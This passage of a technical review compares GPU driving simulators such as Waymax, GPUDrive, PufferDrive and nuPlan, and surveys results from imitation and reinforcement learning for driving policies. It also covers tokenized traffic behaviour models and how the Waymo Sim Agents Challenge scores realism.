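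Padding uses extra memory, though. Waymax ran out of memory when Fu and colleagues tried to run 16 complete scenes at once while controlling every object. Kazemkhani and colleagues could not run more than 16 Waymax scenes in parallel in their tests.

### How fast it runs

Fu and colleagues timed Waymax on an Nvidia V100 GPU. With one controlled car, a step that includes all the metrics takes 0.75 milliseconds for one scene and 2.48 for sixteen, or about three times as long for sixteen times the work. Computing the metrics takes most of the time for sixteen scenes because the off-road test has to search for nearby road points. On a workstation CPU, the step for one scene takes 131 milliseconds. However, the GPU's advantage depends on which CPU it is compared with. In a second benchmark in the same paper, a server CPU took about 10 milliseconds to move up to 128 objects and compute the metrics.

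Simulating sixteen complete scenes of 80 steps takes 279 milliseconds. At that rate, eight GPUs would need about 96 seconds for the 44,000 evaluation scenes, which agrees with the reported time of under two minutes. In the 279-millisecond runs, the car repeats its recorded actions, so a policy with a large neural network would take longer.

Harmel and colleagues report 0.52 milliseconds for one scene and 0.82 for sixteen on the same type of GPU. For sixteen scenes, this is three times as fast as Waymax, but the comparison may not be entirely fair because the Waymax figure includes the time to compute every metric. Their simulator also does nothing with the other traffic except replay it.

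### Scene steps and agent steps

Simulator speeds are hard to compare because some developers count scene steps, which each move a whole scene forward by a tenth of a second, and others count agent steps, which each move one road user. With every object controlled, Waymax takes 2.86 milliseconds to advance sixteen scenes, or about 5,600 scene steps per second. If all 128 places in each scene were occupied, this would equal 716,000 agent steps per second.

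Kazemkhani and colleagues measure the speed of their simulator, GPUDrive, in agent steps. It reaches 2.3 million per second, including steps for parked cars, or about 200,000 counting only road users that have a destination. A scene has 10.8 of these road users on average, so GPUDrive advances roughly 18,500 scenes per second. The Zoox simulator takes 0.82 milliseconds to advance sixteen scenes, or about 19,500 scenes per second. The two simulators are probably similar in speed, although the hardware differs. Comparing 2.3 million with 19,500 would make GPUDrive seem more than a hundred times faster, because the first figure counts agent steps and the second counts scenes.

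Training is slower than simulation alone because the policy also has to choose actions and learn from them. For GPUDrive, Kazemkhani and colleagues report 200,000 to 500,000 controlled-agent steps per second in one place and 30 million steps per hour, or about 8,300 per second, in another. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPUDrive's training speed as 50,000 steps per second in a table and about 30,000 in the text. It reports 320,000 for its own simulator, PufferDrive, on a single consumer GPU.

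The time needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a more useful comparison. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues measured how long it took to train policies that reach 80% of their goals. Training took about 48 hours in Nocturne, an older simulator that runs on ordinary processors, compared with 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive. Some of that gain comes from better learning algorithms rather than faster simulation.

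### GPUDrive, PufferDrive and nuPlan

Kazemkhani and colleagues built GPUDrive at New York University for training many agents at once, writing it in C++ on top of a game engine. GPUDrive reserves memory only for the agents present instead of padding every scene to the same size. It rules out pairs of objects that are far apart before checking for collisions, and it drops unneeded points from straight road lines, which reduces the number of points by a factor of 10 to 15. An agent can observe everything within a set radius, only what a simulated lidar would detect, or only what lies within a human's field of view.

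Each agent's goal in GPUDrive is the last position in its recording, so Charraut and colleagues' objection to recorded end points applies here too. The simulator does not model lanes. About 2% of the goals are unreachable because the dataset mislabels features such as car park exits as solid road edges, and the agents with those goals replay their recordings instead.

PufferDrive is a rebuild of GPUDrive in C. It can use Waymo's scenes and also the artificial towns of CARLA, an open driving simulator, where agents receive one new goal after another. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation describes two default settings that can easily distort a test. Agents that the policy doesn't control stay frozen unless the user marks them for replay. After an agent reaches its goal, it returns to its starting point and the others disappear, so it cannot hit another vehicle for the rest of the run.

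nuPlan is older and works differently. Motional, a company developing driverless cars, proposed it as a benchmark for planners. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, had announced 1,500 hours, and later papers such as *CarPlanner* (2025) still use that number. Humans drove throughout, unlike in Waymo's recordings. The dataset excludes night and heavy rain, when Motional's software would have tracked objects less reliably.

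A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds. The policy proposes a path, and a separate controller calculates the acceleration and steering needed to follow it, so a policy cannot score well with a path that no car could drive. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow lane centres at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

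nuPlan combines its metrics into a single score. It takes a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), and multiplies it by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. A drive that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 gets 15/16, or 0.94. If the policy leaves the drivable area, the score is 0. Counting only at-fault collisions makes a considerable difference. When Charraut and colleagues let the Intelligent Driver Model control the ego vehicle among replayed traffic, it collided in 7.5% of scenes but was at fault in only 3.25%.

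| Simulator | Scenes | Other traffic | Reported speed | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | Waymo dataset, 9 s | Replay, Intelligent Driver Model or the user's own model | About 6,500 scene steps/s with one controlled car (V100) | Code and data for non-commercial use |
| GPUDrive | Waymo dataset, 9 s | Replay or trained policies | About 200,000 controllable-agent steps/s | Open-source code; data for non-commercial use |
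| PufferDrive | Waymo dataset, 9 s; CARLA towns, longer | Self-play, replay or frozen | 320,000 agent steps/s, including training (RTX 4080) | Public code; Waymo data for non-commercial use |
| nuPlan | Motional's own recordings, 15 s | Replay or Intelligent Driver Model | 100 to 1,000 times slower than GPU simulators, according to Charraut and colleagues | Open-source code |

Waymo offers its dataset free under a non-commercial licence, which also restricts what a company can do with Waymo scenes in GPUDrive or PufferDrive.

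### Releases and upkeep

PufferDrive shows the clearest signs of active development. Version 2.0 came out on 30 December 2025, and the developers plan to add support for traffic lights and maps with overpasses in version 3.0. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used version 2.0 for its experiments, and *Comfort by Construction* (2026) used PufferDrive as recently as September. GPUDrive appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, but its developers have since turned to PufferDrive.

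The installation instructions in the Waymax documentation are for the current code, not a numbered release, so two papers that name Waymax may have used different versions. Researchers also continue to extend nuPlan. *nuPlan-R* (2025), for example, replaces nuPlan's rule-based cars with learned ones.

### What the simulators leave out

Waymax produces no camera images, so a policy trained in it gets no practice at visual tasks such as spotting a pedestrian in the rain. GPUDrive's simulated lidar measures only distances to boxes of equal height, so agents can't see over the bonnet of a parked car. Simulators that render realistic images need far more computing power.

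Each scene also simulates only eight seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s covers 80 metres. This is too short to reveal that a policy would block a junction for half a minute. Longer runs, however, would worsen the mismatch between the ego vehicle and the replayed traffic.

Boxes represent road users crudely. They have no indicators, and a pedestrian represented by a box can't make eye contact or wave a car through. A vehicle's box also includes empty space around its mirrors and sensors. Harmel and colleagues had people check 50 scenes for each of their collision and off-route tests. Every label was correct under the tests' definitions, but the tests were strict, and some "collisions" were only overlaps between the corners of boxes.

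The recorded boxes also contain errors. When Fu and colleagues replayed the human drives through the bicycle model, 0.62% of scenes registered a collision and 0.34% a departure from the road, which they attributed to noise in the data. In the delta action space, 4.33% of the human drives were physically impossible by the simulator's limits. Small position errors can cause this, because at ten samples a second, a single position that is off by three centimetres changes the calculated acceleration by 6 m/s². Charraut and colleagues had the same problem when they applied nuPlan's comfort limits to Waymo's recordings. Only 40% of the human drives passed, and 82% did after they removed the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Once a policy fails on only about 1% of these scenes, such errors may account for a large share of the remaining failures, and researchers then have to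 inspect the failed scenes one by one.

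## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to imitation

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy at Waymo with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and compared it with policies trained by only one of these methods. They cut recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. They kept all drives by one car on one day in the same set, so no test scene could continue a training scene.

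### One objective from two signals

The method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning (BC) with soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm that gives a bonus for varied actions. The policy maximises

E[Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] + λ E₍s,a₎∼D [log π(a | s)]

The first average is over situations the policy reaches in the simulator. Q is the critic's estimate of the return, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the policy's actions are. The second average is the cloning objective over the recordings D, and λ sets its weight. The critic learns from rewards alone, as in ordinary SAC. Both terms guide the policy in situations that resemble the recordings, but elsewhere it relies mainly on the rewards. In practice, Lu and colleagues made one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

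The reward is the sum of two penalties:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The penalties begin when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. A car half a metre inside the edge loses 0.5 points per step, a car at the edge loses 1, and a car a metre or more beyond it loses 2. The reward leaves out red lights, lanes, speed limits and progress, so the policy has to learn about those from the recordings.

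The early warning probably helps because the discount factor is only 0.92. The recordings have 15 steps per second, so a collision one second ahead counts for 29% of its full weight. In tests on a tenth of the difficult training scenes, the graded penalties led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road. Small safety margins, similar weights for the two penalties, and a balance between imitation and reward also helped.

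All other road users followed log replay, so they could not react to the car. The imitation term had the side benefit of keeping the car near its recorded path, where the replayed traffic was still realistic.

### Results on difficult and ordinary scenes

A classifier ranked another four million scenes by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. Lu and colleagues used the ranking to build test sets from the hardest 1% (1,200 scenes), 10% (19,000) and 50% (66,000). They ran each method three times. The table gives the average failure rates, in per cent, of policies trained on the hardest 10%, which were generally the best scenes to train on. MGAIL is the adversarial method that imitates in closed loop.

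| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress ratio, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The paper's main result is a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest 1% of scenes, from 4.21% with MGAIL to 2.59% with BC-SAC. In a test set of 1,200 scenes, that is about 31 failures instead of 51. The standard deviation between runs was 0.95 percentage points for MGAIL, or about 11 scenes, and 0.31 points for BC-SAC. With three runs per method, the difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a t-test. But BC-SAC also beat MGAIL on these scenes after training on all scenes (3.72% against 7.28%) and after training on the hardest 1% (3.61% against 4.24%). The improvement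 is probably real, though 38% is a rough estimate of its size.

On all scenes, BC-SAC did slightly worse than MGAIL, with about 281 failures per 10,000 scenes against 245, but that difference is within the variation between runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that reinforcement learning made ordinary driving safer. BC-SAC also drove more slowly and covered less ground. This may be easy to fix, since a small reward for progress got the car considerably further without much loss of safety, although a large one made the driving worse.

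BC-SAC unexpectedly failed more often on all scenes than on the hardest 10%. This may be partly because the set of all scenes comes from different recordings. Replayed cars may also run into the policy's car when it drives more slowly than the human did, even in easy traffic. SAC, which drove the slowest, had the highest failure rate on all scenes.

The methods differed in more than their objectives. Lu and colleagues tuned the training settings for BC-SAC and reused them for SAC, which might have done better with its own. The cloned policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC could choose any value within the limits. SAC often used extreme values, so the car swerved and changed speed abruptly. Adding the imitation term made the distribution of actions much more like that of the human drivers.

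### Collisions caused by replay

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each of two policies by cause, using scenes from the hardest 1% and 10%.

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Strayed into another lane or merged badly and collided | 7 | 0 |
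| Struck by a replayed road user after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the headline figure understates the benefit. If the same proportions held on the hardest 1%, BC-SAC would cause its own failure in 1.6% of scenes and MGAIL in 3.6%, a reduction of about 55%. This is a rough calculation from a small sample. BC-SAC did worse on failures in other lanes, as MGAIL had none. The reward doesn't penalise crossing a lane line, so a policy may learn to cross one to stay a metre away from a parked car.

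Log replay is a good way to compare training methods because every policy meets the same cars at the same places and times, but it cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the policy. This can help a policy as well as hurt it. For example, if an oncoming car slowed down to let the recorded driver turn, it also slows down for a policy that has given no sign of turning. Lu and colleagues name reactive traffic as a next step.

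### Choosing scenes by difficulty

The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. When Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest 10% of scenes instead of all of them, the failure rate on the hardest 1% fell from 9.74% to 5.79% for cloning and from 7.28% to 4.21% for MGAIL, both reductions of just over 40%. Some of the improvement may be due to the source of the recordings, because the difficult training scenes, unlike the full training set, came from the same collection as the difficult test scenes.

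The classifier came from *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). Waymo regularly tests planners under development in simulations of recorded scenes, and people check the apparent problems. These tests had produced 5,600 scenes in which a planner caused a collision or near miss. The researchers added 80,000 scenes in which the planner caused neither, a small fraction of those available.

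Their model first turns each scene into two top-down images, one of the recording car's path and one of the road and the other road users. A network learns to tell whether two such images belong to the same scene, and in doing so learns a compact description of each. A smaller network then uses these descriptions to predict whether a planner will fail. Its score, between 0 and 1, can rank scenes but isn't a true probability, because failures are heavily overrepresented in the training set. Scoring a scene this way takes much less computation than simulating it.

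Bronstein and colleagues tested the scores on a policy trained by imitation alone, using a mixture of MGAIL and cloning. They had over 14,000 hours of driving, but in about half of a sample they examined, nothing else on the road was moving. Training on a random tenth of the data gave a failure rate, which includes leaving the route, of 3.28%, practically the same as the 3.33% from training on all of it. Training on the easiest tenth gave 5.91%.

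Training only on the hardest tenth reduced collisions from 1.46% to 1.23% of scenes. In the easiest scenes, however, this policy did no better than one trained on a random tenth, and it was especially poor at following the route and staying on the road. The best overall result came from a policy whose training began with equal shares of all ten difficulty levels and gradually moved towards shares proportional to each level's average score. By the end, the hardest tenth supplied about 35% of the examples and the easiest about 1%. This policy failed in 2.92% of scenes and collided in 1.25%, about 15% fewer collisions than with all the data. The averages come from ten training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this field, but the gain in overall failures is less than two standard errors.

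A fixed score doesn't reflect what a policy has already learned. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) updated the scores during training. They trained with self-play in GPUDrive, without an imitation term. One of their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of vehicles that reach their goals in a scene. It is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do, so training concentrates on scenes that the policy can sometimes solve.

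The program then ranks the scenes it has seen and replays them with a probability that depends mostly on rank^(−1/β). It also favours scenes it has not used recently. Earlier work in other fields set β between 0.1 and 1. With β = 1, the top scene is 10,000 times as likely to be replayed as the one ranked 10,000th. Koprulu and colleagues mostly used β = 4, which reduces that ratio to ten and keeps the training varied.

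With 1,000 training scenes, this kind of selection reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random sampling and took 77% less time. With 80,000 scenes, the p(1 − p) score reduced the number of steps by 72%, but preferring scenes with many vehicles worked equally well. The test was also easy, because the public test recordings contain only 11 time steps and GPUDrive uses the last recorded position as the goal, so goals were only about one second of driving away. A vehicle could also collide on the way and still count as successful. Selection made training faster but did not make the driving more human-like, because the reward stayed the same.

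### Baselines on public scenes

Fu and colleagues trained several policies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as baselines for Waymax users. The simulated cars in these tests adjusted their speed using the Intelligent Driver Model, so the failure rates are not comparable with those from tests that replayed recorded traffic.

| Driver | Collision (%) | Off-road (%) | Progress ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
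| Recorded human, finite set of controls | 0.67 | 0.41 | 100 |
| Cloning, finite set of controls | 4.59 | 1.11 | 130 |
| Cloning, continuous controls | 11.20 | 13.59 | 137 |
| Wayformer, a motion forecasting model | 10.68 | 7.89 | 124 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN), trained in replay | 4.91 | 4.31 | 215 |

The human's recorded collisions are due mostly to errors in the recorded boxes, so their rate roughly measures how often such errors produce false collisions. These errors could explain at most about a seventh of the cloned policy's collisions.

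Restricting the controls to a finite set helped cloning a great deal. Fu and colleagues suggest that it makes distinct options, such as going and waiting, easier to represent. Unstable training may also partly explain the continuous version's worse results, since its off-road rate had a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points over three runs. But a finite set doesn't suit every kind of action. Another cloned policy, which chose its change of position from a finite set, made physically impossible movements in 66% of scenes.

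Reinforcement learning alone did not improve on imitation here. The Q-network collided about as often as the cloned policy and left the road four times as often. It trained for 30 million steps with a reward made up only of penalties. Such a reward does not specify how fast to drive, so policies trained with it can end up at very different speeds. This one drove about twice as far as the human, while Waymo's SAC policy, also trained only with penalties, covered 71% of the human's distance. Fu and colleagues kept the designs simple and expected others to improve on them considerably.

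With its route as an input, the cloned policy left the route in 0.96% of scenes, down from 2.31% without it. Off-road events fell from 1.45% to 1.11% and collisions from 4.92% to 4.59%. A policy without the route has to predict which way to go at each junction, and some of its errors are wrong predictions.

### Reinforcement learning without imitation

When Charraut and colleagues compared the methods again in 2025, plain SAC beat BC-SAC. They used V-Max, their training framework for Waymax, and tested in replayed traffic. Their main measure is the share of scenes in which the car does not collide, leave the road or run a red light. The recorded human drivers scored 98.1%, SAC 97.4%, BC-SAC 96.6% and PPO 90.8%. PDM, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, scored 93.4%, and cloning 79.4%. Training the SAC policy took 36 hours on one modest GPU.

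The new reward probably explains some of the difference from Waymo's result. SAC now received 0.2 points for each step that brought it further along the route and lost 0.6 for leaving the route, so it no longer needed recordings to learn to make progress. Tuning may explain more. Charraut and colleagues put most of their effort into SAC, and they blame limited tuning for the poor results of cloning and PPO. Their cloned policy collided in 13.1% of scenes, against 4.6% for the cloned policy in Waymax's own baselines, although the Waymax test used reactive traffic, which made collisions easier to avoid. They also report only the best of three runs for each method, and SAC and BC-SAC are less than a percentage point apart. Their benchmark therefore shows that a policy can come close to the human failure rate on these scenes without imitation, but it doesn't establish that imitation is harmful.

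The human drives failed in 1.9% of scenes, mostly or entirely because of errors in the data, and SAC failed in 2.6%, which leaves little room for further progress on this measure. The gap in comfort was larger. By the benchmark's limits on acceleration and turning, 80% of human drives were comfortable, but only 53% of SAC's were. BC-SAC also scored 53%, so the imitation term didn't make the ride smoother in this case. Cloning scored 93%, partly because its policy drove timidly.

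Rewarding comfort directly did not work either. Charraut and colleagues compared three versions of the reward:

| Reward | Scenes without failure (%) | Progress ratio (%) | Comfortable scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights | 96.7 | 79 | 57 |
| The same, plus terms for route and progress | 97.3 | 165 | 50 |
| The same, plus terms for comfort, speed and speeding | 96.2 | 200 | 35 |

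The version with an explicit comfort bonus gave the least comfortable driving, apparently because the incentive to drive fast was stronger.

Another test fits the theory of compounding errors well. Charraut and colleagues added random disturbances to the car's first ten time steps, so that the policy took over in an unusual position. On 294 scenes, the cloned policy's score fell from 85% to 35%. The score of SAC, whose training included recovering from its own mistakes, fell only from 97% to 95%.

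But training on one dataset's scenes doesn't fully prepare a policy for another's. A SAC policy trained on Waymo's scenes scored 88% on nuPlan's, where a policy trained on nuPlan scored 95%. The drop was larger in the other direction, with the nuPlan policy scoring 77% on Waymo's scenes. Training on both gave 96% on Waymo's scenes and 95% on nuPlan's. Replacing the attention-based network with a simpler one also reduced the score, from 97% to 88%, a drop more than ten times the gap between SAC and BC-SAC.

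### Rewarding closeness to the human

Reinforcement learning can also serve imitation directly, if the reward is for staying near the recorded drive. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, did this at Mercedes-Benz. At each step, their policy receives

r = 0.7 exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 exp(−|Δv| / 4)

where δ is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position at that moment, κ is the distance the human covered in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. (A small constant prevents division by zero when the human is standing still.) A policy that drives at the right speed but is off by one step's travel gets 0.80 points, and one that is off by three steps' travel gets 0.56. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds. Without it, the nuPlan score in replayed traffic fell from 90.4 to 50.5 out of 100.

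The run ends with a penalty of one point if the car collides, leaves the drivable area or goes more than twice as fast as the human. Canevaro and colleagues describe the method as imitation, with reinforcement learning only as the tool for optimising it, but these rules also contribute to the score, which dropped to 80.1 when collisions no longer ended the run.

In effect, the method gets a correction for every situation the policy reaches, as DAgger does, but without asking an expert. It can train only in replayed traffic, because if the other cars reacted, the recorded path might no longer be sensible to follow.

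The most direct test compared four ways of training the same small network on nuPlan. The table shows scores on the benchmark's main set of test scenes, with replayed traffic and with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial imitation | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning combined with reinforcement learning, after Lu and colleagues | 77.2 | 78.1 |
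| Reward for staying near the recorded drive | 90.4 | 86.5 |

All three closed-loop methods beat cloning by a wide margin in reactive traffic. The exact margins are somewhat uncertain because the combined method is a reimplementation that uses PPO instead of SAC, and the nuPlan results don't include a measure of variation between runs. Cloning also looks unusually weak here, since published planners that learn from recordings without closed-loop practice score between 84 and 90 in replayed traffic, helped by more complex networks and, in some cases, artificially disturbed examples.

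Retraining the networks of three such planners with the new reward gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. In reactive traffic, PlanTF's score rose by 1.3 points, PLUTO's by 5.3 and Diffusion Planner's by 3.3. Canevaro and colleagues had to change the networks' inputs and outputs to retrain them, so even these gains may not be due to the training method alone.

They conclude that the training method explains much of a planner's performance, whatever the size of its network. Enlarging the network from 112,000 to 2.3 million parameters raised the reactive score from 82.2 to 86.5, and going to 8.7 million brought no further gain. At every size, training with the new reward beat cloning by more than 50 points. This seems to conflict with V-Max, where a simpler network scored ten percentage points lower. But that network may differ in an important way from DriveMLP, which processes every road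 user with the same small network and averages the results, so it doesn't have to learn separately about the car in each position on the list.

The results also show how much a ranking can depend on the simulated traffic. Flow Planner, the best earlier planner in the comparison, scores 90.4 in replayed traffic, the same as DriveMLP, but 83.3 in reactive traffic, where DriveMLP scores 86.5. On a second set of scenes, Flow Planner leads by 3.5 points in replayed traffic and trails by 4.1 in reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that planners trained on fixed recordings learn to infer the right action from the other cars' movements, which in a recording already reflect what the human driver did. Those clues disappear once the other cars respond to the policy instead. DriveMLP's training included the same clues, but also the results of its own actions.

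The comparison leaves out rule-based planners and planners that learn from rewards based on traffic rules, so DriveMLP leads only other imitators in it. Its advantage also shrinks in unusual situations. On the 80 official scenes of InterPlan, a benchmark that adds rare and difficult interactions to nuPlan, DriveMLP scored 37, about the same as Flow Planner, while PLUTO scored 49. The failures Canevaro and colleagues illustrate are ordinary driving errors: turning too wide, braking too late and missing a gap in traffic.

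## Learned models of other road users and how realistic they are

A policy can do well in simulation because the simulated traffic makes up for its mistakes. Fu and colleagues measured this effect in Waymax with their deep Q-network. They trained one version among replayed cars and another among cars that set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, then tested each in both kinds of traffic.

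| Training traffic | Test traffic | Collision (%) | Off-road (%) | Progress ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Replayed | 8.67 | 5.16 | 194 |
| Replayed | Rule-based | 4.91 | 4.31 | 215 |
| Rule-based | Replayed | 25.15 | 4.91 | 163 |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 6.50 | 3.74 | 178 |

The policy trained among rule-based cars collided nearly four times as often in replayed traffic, where the other cars do not react to it. A rule-based car brakes whenever the ego vehicle is in front of it. If the policy pulls out into a gap that is too small, the car behind slows down, so there is no collision and the policy loses no reward. Training therefore does little to teach it to wait for a larger gap.

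Replay causes some of these collisions, but the policy trained on replay faced the same cars and collided in only 8.67% of scenes, so the training traffic accounts for the other 16 percentage points. The standard deviation over three runs was about one point. The policy trained with rule-based cars collided more often than the policy trained on replay, even when both were tested among rule-based cars. Off-road rates were similar in all four pairings of training and test traffic, so training with rule-based cars seems to have harmed only how the policy dealt with other vehicles.

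*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed cars as too aggressive and rule-based cars as too accommodating. Behaviour models are meant to fall between the two.

### Predicting traffic like text

Many of the best behaviour models work like language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *MotionLM* predicts movement this way. It divides each road user's path into half-second steps and describes each step with one of 169 motion tokens. Each token combines one of 13 values for movement along one axis with one of 13 for the other. The value zero means "move as far as in the last step", so a car at a steady speed repeats the same token, and a small vocabulary is enough.

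The model consists of a scene encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the map, the traffic lights and the recent movements of all road users into a set of vectors. The decoder then generates their future movements one step at a time. At each step, it uses these vectors and all the tokens generated so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token of every road user. It then draws one token for each road user and adds these to the sequence. Generating eight seconds of movement for two cars takes 16 steps and 32 tokens.

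The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₙ,ₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Here S is the scene, aₙ,ₜ is the token of road user n at step t, and Aₜ stands for all the tokens at that step. Road users choose independently within a step and can respond to one another from the next step on. This simplification is reasonable because a driver needs at least half a second to release the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

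Suppose car A is waiting to turn left and car B is coming towards it. To keep the example small, A can only go or wait, and B can only keep its speed or brake. In the first step, the model gives A a probability of 0.3 of going and B a probability of 0.9 of keeping its speed. If A has gone, the model gives it a probability of 0.9 of continuing in the second step, and B a probability of 0.8 of braking. The future in which A sets off while B keeps its speed, and A then continues while B brakes, has the probability

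(0.3 × 0.9) × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.19

Suppose that B brakes in the second step with a probability of only 0.1 if A has waited. B then brakes in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of futures overall. A model that predicted the two cars separately could correctly predict that A sets off in 30% of futures and that B brakes in 31%. But if it combined these predictions at random, A would set off without B braking in 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 21% of futures, compared with only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% in the joint model.

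Since each token depends only on earlier ones, researchers can also fix one car's movements and have the model generate the other road users' responses. A simulator needs this when a policy drives that car. Models that predict whole paths at once can learn that two cars tend to slow down together without learning which one is reacting to the other. *MotionLM* avoids the worst of these errors, though recordings alone cannot guarantee that a model learns the true causes.

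SMART (Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to every road user in the scene. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) reports that SMART has 2,048 motion tokens, each a typical half-second of movement. SMART also divides the map into five-metre pieces and describes each by one of 1,024 map tokens. Much of the later work starts from SMART because its code is public and its smallest version has only seven million parameters.

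### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of realism, because the recording shows only one of several futures that may be equally plausible. Montali and colleagues therefore based scores in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge on how probable the real future is, as estimated from simulated ones. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users.

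The original version used nine features:

- Motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- Interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision.
- Map: distance to the road edge, and departures from the road.

For a feature such as speed, the scoring program collects a road user's values from all time steps of all 32 futures and sorts them into a histogram. For each moment of the recording, it then looks up the share of simulated values p̂(xₜ) that fall in the same bin as the real value xₜ. The likelihood for the feature is the geometric mean of these shares:

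m = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log p̂(xₜ)]

Suppose a real car stood still for four seconds and then drove at 5 m/s for four seconds. If all 32 simulated futures copy it exactly, half of the values fall in each of two bins. Every real value then has a probability of 0.5, and m is 0.5. If the simulated car never moves, the real driving speeds fall in an empty bin and m is almost zero. (The program adds a small constant to every bin so that it never has to take the logarithm of zero.)

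A collision or road departure counts at most once per simulated future. If the real car did not collide and the simulated car collides in four of the 32 futures, the simulated car's collision likelihood is about 28/32, or 0.875.

The final score is a weighted average over features and scenes. Collisions and departures from the road originally had twice the weight of the other features. According to Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, they now count for a quarter of the score each, and the four motion features together count for a fifth. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists a tenth feature, running red lights, for the 2025 version.

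### The leading scores

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, as the example of the stationary car shows. Montali and colleagues measured 0.722 for the recorded drivers on the 2023 version, when the best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists 0.833 for the recorded drivers. That figure comes from a 2024 paper, so it is probably for the 2024 version.

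*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reported a score of 0.7858 for the model SMART-R1 in September 2025, then the highest on the leaderboard. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.7867 in May 2026. The second score is based on the assumption that the simulated cars never run a red light, so the difference of 0.0009 is no reason to prefer either model. Both scores are 0.04 to 0.05 below that of the recorded drivers.

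| Driver or model | Score | Version of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 2023 |
| MVTE, best entry of 2023 | 0.645 | 2023 |
| Recorded drivers | 0.722 | 2023 |
| SUMO, rule-based traffic | 0.653 | 2024 |
| SMART, 7 million parameters | 0.7591 | 2024 |
| SMART, 102 million parameters | 0.7614 | 2024 |
| SMART, 7 million parameters, with CAT-K | 0.7702 | 2024 |
| Recorded drivers | 0.833 | Probably 2024 |
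| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 2025 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 | 2025 weights, red lights assumed perfect |

The figure for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Learned models beat SUMO by about 0.1, far more than they differ from one another. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but it invites researchers on its *Challenges* page to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

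### What the score misses

Cornelisse tested the metric by altering recorded drives. On a set of scenes without collisions or road departures, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures lowered the score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single future hardly changed the score, because the program only checks whether a future contains a collision, not how many it contains or how severe they are.

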